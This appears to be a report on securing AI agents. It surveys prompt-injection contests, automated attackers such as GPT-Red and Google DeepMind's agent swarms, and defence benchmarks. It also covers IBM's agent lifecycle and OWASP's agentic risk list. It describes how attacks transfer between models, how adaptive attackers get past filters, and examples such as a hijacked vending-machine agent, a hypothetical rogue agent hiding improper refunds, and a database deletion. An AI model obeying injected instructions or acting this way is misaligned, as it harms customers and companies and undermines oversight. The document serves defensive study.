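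They also reran 2,679 successful attacks against every model. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model, while none of those that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One group of nearly identical messages succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker can therefore develop a message against one company's agent and reuse it on another's, even if the agents run on different models.

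The contest made attacks easier in some ways than they would be in real life. Attackers could read the conversation up to the point of injection and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. Most of the models ran with their reasoning mode off, which may have weakened them. For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues describe the success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But the scoring also lowered the rates, because every rough draft counted as an attempt and an attack usually didn't count as a success if the agent's reply revealed it.

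It's also hard to tell from contests whether models are improving. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* describes an earlier Gray Swan contest with about one violation every 25 chats. The later contest had one success every 31 attempts, but it also required concealment.

### How a small rate adds up

Even a 1% attack success rate gives little protection when an attacker can try many times, for example by sending 500 messages through a shop's ticket form. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%.

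| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |

Even a tenfold improvement, from 1% to 0.1%, leaves a persistent attacker with a good chance of success.

Attempts are rarely independent, though, as CAISI's test with 25 attempts showed. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.5 against an adaptive attacker in coding tasks: 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have risen from 4.7% to 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. Some scenarios are probably much harder to attack than others, as in CAISI's test. If attempts succeed 2% of the time in half of a company's scenarios and never in the rest, the average success rate per attempt is 1%, but after 500 attempts in each scenario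 the attacker will have succeeded in almost exactly half of them, and further attempts won't help.

The table therefore tends to exaggerate the risk in a typical scenario. It can also understate the risk, because attackers learn from failed attempts and may improve. When a company tests repeated attempts, the scenario with the weakest defences matters most, because attackers will end up targeting it.

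The rate also depends heavily on the test. Opus 4.5 had a rate of 0.5% per attempt in the public contest and 4.7% in Anthropic's coding test, which used different attackers and tasks.

### Training against an attacker that learns too

Developers had been training models to resist prompt injections since 2024, but mostly on attacks collected beforehand. Nasr and colleagues noted that this approach had failed years earlier in image recognition, where attackers alter pictures slightly to fool a model. Training gave image models meaningful protection only when it included new attacks generated against the model as it learned.

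According to SecurityWeek, Google had already trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks from an automated red-teaming system because adaptive attacks had raised the success rate against Gemini 2.0's defences in 16 of 24 cases. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that this training lowered the attack success rate without much effect on ordinary tasks, but warned that "no model is completely immune."

OpenAI did this on a far larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to attack other models. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and the training reinforces those that score well. The attacker scored when it hijacked an agent, and the defending models scored when they resisted while completing the user's task, so they couldn't do well by refusing everything. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new weaknesses,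 which gave the defenders harder examples to learn from.

Two details kept the exercise realistic. The attacker could change only text that an outsider might control, such as one search result or a few ordinary files, and automatic checks rejected any other change. The attacker also faced several defenders at once; against only one, it tended to settle on a single style of attack.

The training used about as much computing power as OpenAI spends on reinforcement learning for one of its main models. OpenAI then included GPT-Red's attacks in the training of GPT-5.6, and Wallace and colleagues tested the result in several ways:

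| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| Attacks that people wrote for the public contest | Resisted all of them |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the contest's scenarios | Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Strong attacks, datasets and a type of task kept out of training | Resisted just over 50% to 89%, depending on the test |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

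This is a large improvement. Fake reasoning was among the most effective attacks in 2025, both in the contest and in the tests by Ye and colleagues. But the third row matters most to a company, because its agent will face tasks and attacks that weren't in the training. Some scoring errors made 100% unattainable in that row, so the real figures are probably somewhat better.

OpenAI tested its own model, mostly with its own attacker, and a different attacker might find weaknesses that GPT-Red missed. Wallace and colleagues also say that GPT-Red had less training on images and long conversations. However, the 4% figure is for the model without the additional safeguards of a finished product.

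In the contest's scenarios, GPT-Red found more successful attacks on GPT-5.1 than people had. Nine months earlier, in Nasr and colleagues' comparison, people had done better than the automated attacker. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still think of entirely new kinds of attack. Even so, an automated attacker this good lets a developer test every new version of a model, and criminals will presumably build their own.

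GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent talks to customers, sets prices and orders stock. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red posed as an administrator and got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. A pricing tool that checked which account a request came from would probably have stopped this, however convincing the message was.

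### Gemini 4 Argon and 320 attempts

By autumn 2026, recent Gemini models and some Claude models fell for fewer than 1% of the contest's attacks, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). These attacks were now too weak to test the best models, so the team at Google DeepMind built a stronger attacker to find out whether prompt injection had been solved.

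They created 100 scenarios in which the attacker tried to make the agent carry out a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request. In one, the user books a tutoring session and the attacker wants the agent to record vital signs in a health tracker. A team of 16 attacking AI agents had up to 320 attempts at each scenario. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the defending model resisted every attempt by agents running on Gemini 4 Argon.

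| Defending model | Resisted 150 attempts | Resisted 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon did far better than the other models but still failed in 34 of the 100 scenarios. An attack success rate of only about 0.13% per attempt would be enough to produce that many failures if all the scenarios were equally hard and the attempts were independent. The last three models in the table have weights that anyone can download, and a company that chooses one to save money should assume that a capable attacker can hijack it.

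The attacker's ability made a large difference. When the attacking agents ran on any of the three Flash models, they didn't beat Gemini 4 Argon in any scenario within 150 attempts. When attackers could carry over lessons from earlier scenarios, the share of scenarios in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 150 attempts fell from 35% to 5%. A model's resistance rate can therefore fall after release without any change to the model, because better attackers become available.

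Kurakin and colleagues deliberately chose harmless goals to test only whether a model can tell whose instructions it should follow. A model that can't may still ignore an injected order to steal passwords because it recognises theft. Gemini 4 Argon would probably resist an openly malicious goal more often than a harmless one, so the 34 failures don't mean that an attacker could get it to steal data in a third of cases.

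But a model can't always recognise harm from a single step. Kurakin and colleagues give the example of listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals. Each step is routine for an administrator, but together they amount to a ransomware attack. A $400 refund looks just as ordinary at the online shop, and only the order record shows that the amount is wrong. The study's harmless goals may be a better guide to that sort of fraud than tests with obviously criminal ones, although a refund is closer to a support agent's normal work than a health reading is to a tutoring assistant's.

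The team also switched off the safeguards that Google puts around its models. Google uses several layers of defence for Gemini in Workspace, its office software, so that product should be harder to attack than the models alone. In one small test with the safeguards on, the attackers succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with at most 25 attempts at each. The defending model was Gemini 3.6 Flash, the weakest Gemini model in the main test. But the attacker, the scenarios and the number of attempts all differed from those in the main test, so the result doesn't show how much the safeguards helped.

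A company might also notice 320 suspicious messages, or limit how many one customer can send. This would slow an attacker who had to practise on the company's own agent, but it wouldn't stop one who could rent the same model, build a similar agent and practise in private, as GPT-Red did before it approached the vending machine.

### Ten defences against the same attacker

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) measured what different defences add to a model, using a deliberately limited attacker. The attacker learns only whether its messages succeed, doesn't know which defence it faces, and gets six rounds of revision. Each message also has to work for several different user requests, because a real attacker usually can't know what the user will ask.

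They tested ten defences on five models, using three of AgentDojo's workplaces (Banking, Slack and Travel) and three from AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks. These are the AgentDojo results for GPT-4o mini, with attack success as a share of pairs of user task and attacker goal:

| Defence | Type | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
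| None | | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder | Prompt | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| Progent | System-level | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | System-level | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
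| ROPE | System-level | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | System-level | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

In some rows the adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one because Ma and colleagues required it to use a new message, even when an old one worked better. A real attacker would use whichever succeeded, so the higher figure in each row is the better estimate.

PIGuard had appeared to block the fixed attack completely. It deletes sentences that read like injected instructions, but the adaptive attacker soon found wording that PIGuard missed. PIGuard also deleted so much ordinary text that the agent completed only 43.9% of its tasks. Nasr and colleagues achieved a 71% success rate against PIGuard using an attacker with far more resources and a different setup, so the 28% rate is closer to what an attacker with few resources can achieve than to the worst case.

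Adapting the attack made little difference against Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of rules. CaMeL, which has the model write its whole plan before anything reads outside text, blocked every attack but completed only about a quarter of the tasks. ROPE blocks a tool call if a sensitive value in it, such as a payee's account number, comes from untrusted text. DRIFT was the only system-level defence in the table that did worse against the adaptive attack than against the fixed one. It relies partly on a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task, and an attacker can try to manipulate that model too.

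The adaptive attack succeeded less often on newer models than on GPT-4o mini, which dates from 2024. With no defence, it succeeded in 8.7% of cases on GPT-5.4 mini and 1.8% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Replacing GPT-4o mini with Haiku 4.5 would therefore have reduced successful attacks more than any defence in the table except CaMeL. A defence can still help a newer model. On GPT-5.4 mini, Progent reduced the attack's success rate from 8.7% to 1.5%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 77.2% to 73.7%.

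Ma and colleagues ran each test once, so small differences between defences may be due to chance. Their attacker was also much weaker than GPT-Red or Google DeepMind's team of agents. The system-level defences held up well against it, but they haven't yet been tested against the kind of attacker that broke the filters in 2025.

### Vague requests

Ma and colleagues also sorted the user tasks by how much each request depended on outside text. Some requests specify everything, such as a change of address that includes the new address. Others name the action but leave out a detail, such as a request to pay the bill in a certain file. The vaguest do not specify the action, such as a request to do everything on an online to-do list.

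| Defence on GPT-4o mini | Everything specified | A detail left open | The action left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 60.5% | 79.2% |
| DataFilter | 20.5% | 38.2% | 54.2% |
| PIGuard | 17.3% | 31.1% | 54.2% |
| ProtectAI | 3.9% | 18.5% | 45.8% |
| Progent | 3.1% | 10.1% | 8.3% |

The adaptive attack succeeded far more often on the vague requests, except against the system-level defences. When the user has told the agent to act on whatever a document contains, the attacker does not need to write anything that looks like an instruction. For example, the attacker can put the wrong account number on a bill, and a filter that looks for instructions would find nothing to delete.

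The last column covers only 24 pairs from four user tasks, so its figures are rough. The pattern didn't appear in AgentDyn's everyday errands, one of its three groups of tasks. The system-level defences also succeeded partly by restricting what the agent could do. For many of the vague tasks, Progent and DRIFT allowed it only to read, which blocks the attacker but can also prevent the agent from doing the job.

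A company can apply this finding without buying anything, by giving its agents more specific instructions. Telling the shop's agent to "resolve this ticket" lets a stranger's message determine what the agent does. The shop could instead tell the agent to check whether the ticket reports damage and, if so, refund the sender's own order at the recorded price. This instruction gives an attacker less influence over the agent and is much easier to turn into rules.

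### What Progent costs

Progent's designers reported that it left utility about the same. Independent tests found anything from no cost to an almost complete loss of usefulness.

| Tasks | Model | Completed without Progent | Completed with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, three workplaces | GPT-4o mini | 66.7% | 63.2% |
| AgentDojo, three workplaces | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 78.9% |
| AgentDyn | GPT-4o mini | 46.7% | 6.7% |
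| AgentDyn | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.7% | 1.7% |
| Banking, under attack | Qwen2.5-7B | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack, under attack | Qwen2.5-7B | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace, under attack | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.3% | 28.5% |

The first four rows come from Ma and colleagues. The last three come from Narisetty and colleagues, who tested Progent on a small, old model. They used eight user tasks from each workplace and ran the whole test three times. On average, Progent reduced the success rate of a fixed attack from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to trick the model that writes Progent's rules succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

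That result is encouraging but weak. Narisetty and colleagues tried only one adaptive attack, and they suspect that disguising it for the rule-writing model also made it less persuasive to the agent. In Workspace, the fixed attack never succeeded even without Progent, so the evidence for Progent's protection comes from the other two workplaces. The researchers also work for a security vendor whose products are based on this kind of defence.

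They reported drawbacks that went against that interest. Utility roughly halved in Slack and Workspace, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task because Progent calls a language model to write the rules and again to update them as the agent works. Using the same small model to write the rules may account for part of the utility loss.

That can't explain the collapse on AgentDyn, where Ma and colleagues had GPT-4o write the rules, as Progent's designers did. AgentDyn's tasks are more open-ended, so it's harder to predict from the user's request which tools the agent will need. The agent also gained little safety in return on everyday errands, where 28.5% of adaptive attacks on GPT-4o mini still succeeded.

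The system-level defence ROPE reduced task completion less than this on open-ended work. On the same AgentDyn tasks with GPT-4o mini, 2.9% of adaptive attacks succeeded against ROPE, and the defended agent completed 43.3% of tasks, compared with 46.7% for an undefended agent. Some of the researchers who built AutoDojo also designed ROPE, so the result needs independent testing.

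## The agent development lifecycle, October 2025

Progent, ROPE and the other system-level defences only help if someone works out what an agent may do, writes the rules, tests them, and revises them when the agent changes. In a large company, several departments share that work, so a step can easily end up with no owner. Lifecycle frameworks address this by setting requirements for each stage.

IBM's October 2025 guide, *Architecting secure enterprise AI agents with MCP*, describes a framework called the agent development lifecycle (ADLC). Every page carries the words "Verified by Anthropic", but IBM doesn't explain what Anthropic checked. IBM sells software for building and managing agents, so it has a commercial interest in the process it recommends.

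The ADLC builds on DevSecOps, a common practice in which developers, security staff and operators share responsibility for a program and automate as many checks as they can. IBM thinks agents need more than this, because an agent that passes a test once may fail the same test the next time. Good engineering also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, and an agent with messy prompts can still work well. IBM therefore wants companies to judge agents by their measured behaviour before and after release.

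### Six stages and two loops

Each stage ends with a product that somebody can inspect and a gate, which is a decision about whether the work may continue.

| Stage | Required product | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | A charter, performance targets and a statement of risk appetite | Leadership approves the use case |
| Code and build | Prompts managed like code, tools, and a policy for the agent's memory | The design passes review |
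| Test, optimise and release | Test results, a red-team report and a compliance checklist | The agent meets quality and risk thresholds |
| Deploy | A rollout plan, switches for individual features, and a rollback or off switch | The change advisory process approves the release |
| Monitor | Dashboards, service targets, alert thresholds and instructions for handling alerts | Staff confirm that they are ready to run the agent |
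| Operate | Metrics from audit logs, records of where data came from, and a retirement plan | The compliance review closes |

A company shouldn't follow the order too literally. IBM lists the readiness check after deployment, but it belongs before, because the online shop needs its alerts and instructions in place before the agent serves its first customer. IBM also describes the last two stages inconsistently. In the guide, staff watch live performance under "monitor" and carry out audits under "operate", while IBM's *What is the agent development lifecycle (ADLC)?* reverses these.

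IBM adds two loops to the usual DevSecOps cycle. The experimentation loop runs between building and testing. Developers change a prompt, a tool or the model, run the tests, keep the change if it helps, and try again. The runtime optimisation loop starts after deployment and uses data from live work to improve the agent's quality and reduce its cost.

The experimentation loop has a weakness that the guide doesn't mention. Developers who keep adjusting an agent until it passes a set of tests may end up with one that handles little beyond those tests. The shop should keep some test tickets out of the loop and use them only at the gate, much as CAISI held back some tasks when it developed its attacks.

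### Planning and building the support agent

The shop first decides whether it needs an agent. IBM recommends the simplest solution that works, and gives the example of sorting customers' emails into categories, which takes only a model and a good prompt. Answering the emails is better suited to an agent. The shop might also use a fixed workflow for simple damage claims and keep the agent for complaints that need investigation.

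If the shop goes ahead, its charter must limit the agent's authority. The charter might let the agent refund damaged items up to $100, only on the ticket sender's own order, and require it to pass everything else to a person. By approving the charter, leadership accepts that some refunds within that limit will be wrong.

Performance targets need care too. Support teams often track the containment rate, the share of conversations that the agent finishes without handing over to a person. An agent can raise this rate by paying doubtful claims, so the shop also has to count wrong refunds. IBM warns that even different formulas for the same metric can create different incentives.

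IBM doesn't explain how to turn a risk appetite into rules that a program can enforce. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 355 papers, describe a method from Doshi and colleagues that could fill this gap:

1. List the people the agent affects and what each of them could lose.
2. Work out what the agent would have to do to cause each loss.
3. Write limits on where data may go and on the order of tool calls.

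One possible loss for the shop is a refund on a stranger's order. The refund tool may therefore run only after a lookup has returned an order belonging to the ticket's sender. Doshi and colleagues used a formal model to illustrate the method on a calendar agent, but they haven't tested it in real workflows.

In the build stage, developers write the prompts, the tools and the code that connects them. IBM prefers small tools with one clear purpose, and read-only access unless the job requires more. Permissions can also restrict individual arguments, so the refund tool could reject any amount above the order's price. IBM also wants repeated calls to have no further effect, so if the payment service times out and the agent tries again, the kettle buyer should still get $40, not $80.

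Each agent also gets its own identity, so that an investigator can tell its actions from an employee's. Developers have to build in logging of its tool calls, outputs and reasoning. The agent runs in a sandbox and calls its tools through a gateway, a central service that can authorise and log each call. All of this is harder to change after the design review.

### What goes into the test plan

IBM describes the elements of a test plan in several parts of the guide. For the support agent, they might look like this:

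| Element | What the shop does |
|---|---|
| Expected tool calls | Records the steps a correct run should take for each test ticket, such as read, look up, refund, reply |
| Repeated runs | Runs every ticket many times |
| Model as grader | Has another model check the replies against the order records and the shop's policy |
| Human review | Has staff grade a sample of runs, including ones the model has already graded |
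| Red teaming | Has testers send malicious tickets and try to get around the agent's permissions |
| Comparison | Runs the new version and the one in service on the same tickets |

IBM treats the expected tool calls as optional, and Shazal and Koen would mostly ignore them, since an agent can reach the right result in more than one way. A test that required an exact match would fail an agent for looking up the order twice. The shop could compromise by checking only the steps that matter for safety, such as whether the agent looked up the order before it paid.

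IBM says only that the sample of repeated runs has to be large and varied enough to give "reasonable confidence". To show at 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, a team needs about 300 runs without a failure. To show that it's below 0.1%, the team needs about 3,000. The result applies only to tickets like the ones in the test.

The shop also has to decide what counts as a pass. Ge and colleagues describe AEVAL, a system for testing agents' skills that scores only the first attempt, so an agent gets no credit for correcting a failed one. That is the right rule for refunds, because the agent may already have paid out the money on its first attempt.

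A model can conveniently grade thousands of replies but, as AgentDojo notes, an injection might fool the grader as well as the agent. The shop can use a model to judge whether replies are accurate and polite, and an ordinary program to check payments against the order records. People still have to review the results. In a four-month pilot of another testing tool, AgentEval, Ge and colleagues classed eight alerts as genuine regressions, 12 as borderline and three as false alarms.

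IBM requires a red-teaming report but doesn't specify how many attempts the attackers should get or whether they should adapt their attacks. CAISI's new attacks showed that a report that the agent resisted every attack means little without those details.

IBM calls the version in service the champion and the proposed replacement the challenger. The smaller the difference between them, the more test runs it takes to detect. If the champion handles 95% of tickets correctly and the challenger 97%, the company would need to run each about 1,500 times to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

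### The catalogue and the signed manifest

Once an agent is approved, the company adds it to a catalogue. IBM wants each entry to record the agent's purpose, owner, versions, tools, data boundaries, risks and limits of authority, and to link to the test results, red-team report and approvals. This would supply the inventory that Mandiant often found missing. But a catalogue doesn't control unregistered agents, so the company should also refuse to issue credentials to any agent that isn't in it.

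Each release also needs a signed manifest, a list of exactly what went into the agent. For the shop it might include:

```
agent   support-agent 2.3.0, code commit 8f41c2
model   the vendor's model ID, with its settings
prompt  refund-policy, hash 5be07a
tools   read_ticket 1.4, look_up_customer 2.0, refund 3.1, send_email 1.2
tests   ticket set 14, hash 91ac3d
```

The hashes are checksums of the prompt and the test tickets. The company signs the manifest cryptographically so its deployment system can reject anything that doesn't match. If the agent starts behaving differently, staff can see which component changed between versions.

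The signature shows that nobody has altered the release since the company signed it, but the company may have signed something harmful. A signature would have confirmed that the compromised version of Amazon's coding extension was genuine. Someone still has to review the contents before signing.

The manifest is also weaker for vendor-hosted models. The company can record the model's ID but usually can't hash a model it doesn't hold, so it has to trust the vendor not to change what the ID refers to. IBM asks for a hash only where one is available. It warns that moving to the latest version of the same model can have unpredictable effects, so the company should treat a model update as a new release and test it again.

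Version numbers don't make it obvious when an agent has gained new powers. Version 3.1 of a refund tool might fix a spelling mistake or remove its $100 limit. Ge and colleagues describe AgentRiskBOM, a tool that compares an agent's permissions, tools, memory access and approval rules from one version to the next, so a reviewer could see immediately if the limit had been removed.

### Release, rollback and the off switch

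IBM recommends releasing an agent in steps. In a shadow release, the new version receives copies of live tickets while the old version does the work. In a canary release, the new version handles a small share of the tickets. IBM gives more weight to comparing the two versions this way than to tests before release, because the comparisons use real production data. For a refund agent, the shop has to disconnect the shadow version from the payment service, or customers will be refunded twice.

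Updates can also arrive while an agent is halfway through a task. Ge and colleagues report that Anthropic handled this problem in its Claude Research system by running the old and new versions side by side and moving traffic over gradually.

If something goes wrong, the shop can roll back to the previous version or use the emergency off switch. Rolling back restores the software but doesn't recover money the agent has already sent, so IBM also asks for compensating actions where possible, such as a way to cancel a refund before the bank processes it. IBM recommends off switches for individual tools too, so the shop could disable refunds while the agent continues to answer questions. This makes it easier for staff to act before they are certain there's a problem.

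### Monitoring, changes and retirement

IBM wants companies to track accuracy, speed, cost and customer satisfaction after release, and to watch for gradual changes in behaviour. It also recommends circuit breakers, which stop calls to a service that keeps failing. A circuit breaker might have limited the accounting agent's $50,000 loop.

The runtime optimisation loop then feeds what the company has learned back into the prompts, tools and memory. This could let an untested change into production, or let attackers influence the agent through the tickets and ratings they submit. In *What is agent lifecycle management?*, an IBM article that presents the lifecycle in five phases, McGrath and Downie (2026) say that such changes should go through the same testing, evaluation, approval and documentation as the original release. A busy team may find this the hardest rule to keep, since changing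 one sentence of a prompt takes seconds and repeating the tests may take hours.

In the final stage, staff audit the agent for fairness, security and legal compliance, and eventually retire it. The original guide's advice on retirement focuses on preserving data, code and evidence. McGrath and Downie add that the company should disable the agent's endpoints, revoke its credentials, remove its service accounts, notify users and update the catalogue. Revoking credentials is the most urgent of these steps for security, because thieves like those in the Drift case could still use a retired agent's leftover tokens.

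### Four business risks

IBM groups the security risks of agents into four and matches each with a type of control.

| Risk | Matching control |
|---|---|
| Agents gain access or privileges without approval | Agent identity and access: unique credentials, access granted only when needed, and continuous audit trails |
| Agents leak data or follow malicious prompts | Agent and data protection: gateways that filter prompts and watch for abnormal data sharing, and isolated deployments |
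| Malicious agents attack faster than people can respond | Autonomous defence: active searches for threats, with AI helping to contain attacks |
| Agents drift away from company policy unnoticed | Risk and compliance: regular risk assessments and continuous checks on settings and access |

The first pairing is well chosen, because loose access often contributed to the losses of 2025 and 2026. The second is weaker. Adaptive attackers usually got past the filters that Nasr and colleagues tested, so protection would depend mostly on the isolation and monitoring. IBM doesn't discuss designs such as CaMeL and FIDES, which were already public.

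The four risks leave out two of the routes to a bad refund, compromised components and the agent's own mistakes, but IBM covers both elsewhere in the guide. For compromised components, it recommends listing and scanning everything an agent depends on and accepting only signed software from trusted registries. For mistakes, it relies on testing, approvals for high-impact actions and limits on the agent's authority. A company that planned only for the four risks could overlook errors such as an agent reading $40.00 as $400.

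### No thresholds and no security results

The third gate requires an agent to meet "quality & risk thresholds", but IBM doesn't suggest any or say how many times to run a test. The few performance figures are clients' own targets. A telecoms company wanted 95% accuracy for finished applications and 80% for prototypes, and a healthcare company wanted responses in under ten seconds.

Some vagueness is reasonable, because an agent that drafts meeting notes can be allowed to fail more often than one that pays refunds. But IBM could have said that a threshold for attack success must specify whether it counts attempts or scenarios and whether the attacks are adaptive, and must be paired with a minimum for utility. Without these details, two companies can both report that they followed the ADLC after doing very different amounts of testing.

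The client examples don't show whether the process makes agents more secure. IBM reports that a large US healthcare payer resolved more requests, passed fewer calls to staff and stayed compliant with HIPAA, the US law on health data, but IBM gives no figures for the improvements. The payer introduced red teaming, but IBM doesn't report what the testers found, how often attacks succeeded or whether incidents decreased. The telecoms and banking examples mostly describe what the clients needed.

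McGrath and Downie repeat the healthcare example without giving security results, and add IBM's own human resources agent, AskHR. AskHR resolves 94% of common questions without human help, and support tickets have fallen by 75% since 2016. Both figures measure service, and the second covers a period that began nine years before IBM published the ADLC.

### Microsoft's approach

Microsoft has required its own developers to follow a secure development lifecycle since 2004. In February 2026, it extended the lifecycle to AI (Microsoft, 2026), with guidance on threat modelling, observability, agent memory, agent identities and permissions, model release, and shutdown mechanisms. The guidance covers many of the same subjects as IBM's, but Microsoft doesn't name a product and gate for each stage. Microsoft describes the lifecycle as a way of working, not a checklist, because it wants teams to adapt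 the guidance to their own systems.

That flexibility makes it harder for an outsider to tell whether a team has done the work. Microsoft later proposed a release condition more concrete than most of IBM's gates. If a team can't reconstruct an agent's run from its logs, or detect when untrusted content has entered trusted context, the system may not be ready for production. The shop could test this by running the malicious ticket and asking someone who hadn't seen it to find the sentence that caused the refund.

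Microsoft's *Advance Zero Trust for AI* (2026) also announces something close to a checklist, with 91 tasks in 15 groups for securing software development. Companies work through the tasks in three phases as part of a 12-to-24-month plan. Most of the tasks concern source code and the systems that build and deploy it. Four deal directly with AI-assisted development, including one on approving tools and one on the supply chain for AI models.

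### How much research supports each stage

Ge and colleagues sort their 355 papers by stage of development, with some papers counted under more than one stage. Of these, 215 contribute to testing, 127 to architecture and design, 76 to implementation, 49 to maintenance and only 26 to requirements. A company following the ADLC can therefore find many methods for its third stage but few for its first, where leadership has to decide what the agent may do.

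Most of the evidence also comes from controlled conditions. Of the 517 contributions that researchers evaluated directly, 37 involved real engineering work or production use. Although IBM expects monitoring to improve an agent's design, Ge and colleagues found no implemented or evaluated case in which problems in operation led developers to revise the requirements or the architecture. The documented repairs were narrower, such as a corrected prompt or patched code.

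The framework in the survey that most closely matches IBM's process comes from the digital bank Nubank, which has used it for five customer support deployments. Nubank keeps its prompts under version control, tests each version before releasing it gradually, and measures a new baseline before it changes models. Its agents pass a conversation to a person if a situation falls outside their routines, a data lookup fails or their confidence is low. This shows that a company can run much of the ADLC, but nobody has measured how much each step contributes.

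### How developers build agents

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks*, studied the problems developers raised in 8,710 discussions from 1,575 agent projects on GitHub. They used GPT-4 to summarise each discussion, checking 500 of the summaries by hand, and assigned the problems to lifecycle stages from design to maintenance.

The problems fell into four groups: the agent's logic, its tools, its performance, and conflicts between software versions. More than a fifth of the failures came from agents that did not stop properly. In about 8% of cases, an agent kept calling tools or other agents until it hit a limit on the number of steps. Version conflicts caused roughly a quarter of the obstacles, mostly during deployment and maintenance. These percentages are approximate because Wang and colleagues give different figures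 for the same problems in their introduction and results.

These findings support two of IBM's requirements. A manifest with fixed versions should prevent some of the conflicts, which is especially useful because 96% of the most popular projects combined two or more agent frameworks. Step limits and circuit breakers address the agents that don't stop. But the problems occur at more than one stage. Tool failures, for instance, appeared in design, development, testing and deployment, so reviewing tools only at the design stage isn't enough.

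The study can't show whether developers follow such stages, because Wang and colleagues chose the stages before sorting the discussions into them. They also merged requirements into design because developers often do the two together. This overlap and other studies in the survey by Ge and colleagues suggest that much of what IBM assigns to the planning stage happens during building, often informally. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers, who described revising their agents' instructions and lists of prohibited actions as they went along and struggling to decide how explicit to be. Wen examined 878 instruction files for cybersecurity agents and found signs of a worked example in only 19%.

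IBM's clients had similar trouble, even though large companies have compliance departments and more to lose than GitHub projects do. According to IBM, before adopting the ADLC, the healthcare company relied on testing its chatbot by hand, and the telecoms company struggled to keep track of dozens of agent variants. In a 2026 IBM survey cited by McGrath and Downie, 77% of organisations said their adoption of AI was outpacing their ability to govern it, and 11% of technology chiefs felt fully prepared for the number of agents they expected to have by 2027.

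## Risk lists and government guidance, December 2025 to December 2026

A company that follows IBM's lifecycle still has to decide which risks to plan for and how much to let its agent do. From December 2025, OWASP and several governments published advice on both, nearly all of it voluntary.

### OWASP's ten risks for agents

OWASP's earlier lists covered language-model applications in general, with "excessive agency" as one of ten entries. In December 2025, OWASP published a separate *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (OWASP, 2025), after more than a year of work by over 100 researchers, practitioners and companies. According to OWASP's launch post, the review board included people from NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

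The definitions below are based on *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a presentation by one of the list's leaders. The last column applies them to the online shop's support agent.

| Risk | Meaning | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | An attacker's text changes what the agent is trying to do | The fake notice gets the agent to send out a stranger's order history |
| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | The agent refunds $400 for a $40 kettle |
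| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | An agent acquires or passes on authority it shouldn't have | A manager's access token ends up in the agent's context, and the agent uses it |
| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside tool, model or other component is malicious or compromised | An attacker takes over a scheduling plugin that the shop installed |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | Applies only if the shop adds a tool that runs code |
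| 6. Memory and context poisoning | False information planted in the agent's memory affects later tasks | A customer gets the agent to save a note that her claims need no checks |
| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | Attackers can forge, alter or replay messages between agents | Applies only if the shop adds a second agent, for example to approve refunds |
| 8. Cascading failures | One error spreads through connected agents | A false damage report leads a stock agent to withdraw every kettle from sale |
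| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | People approve something harmful because they trust the agent's account | A manager approves a false claim because the agent wrote that it had checked the order |
| 10. Rogue agents | An agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | The agent pays doubtful claims to avoid passing them to staff, and hides this |

The categories overlap, so a company shouldn't spend long deciding where an incident belongs. OWASP lists the Amazon Q attack under tool misuse, although the attack began with a compromised component. OWASP also uses the Replit database deletion as its example of a rogue agent. That label draws attention to the model's behaviour, but Replit's most useful fix was to separate the development and production databases.

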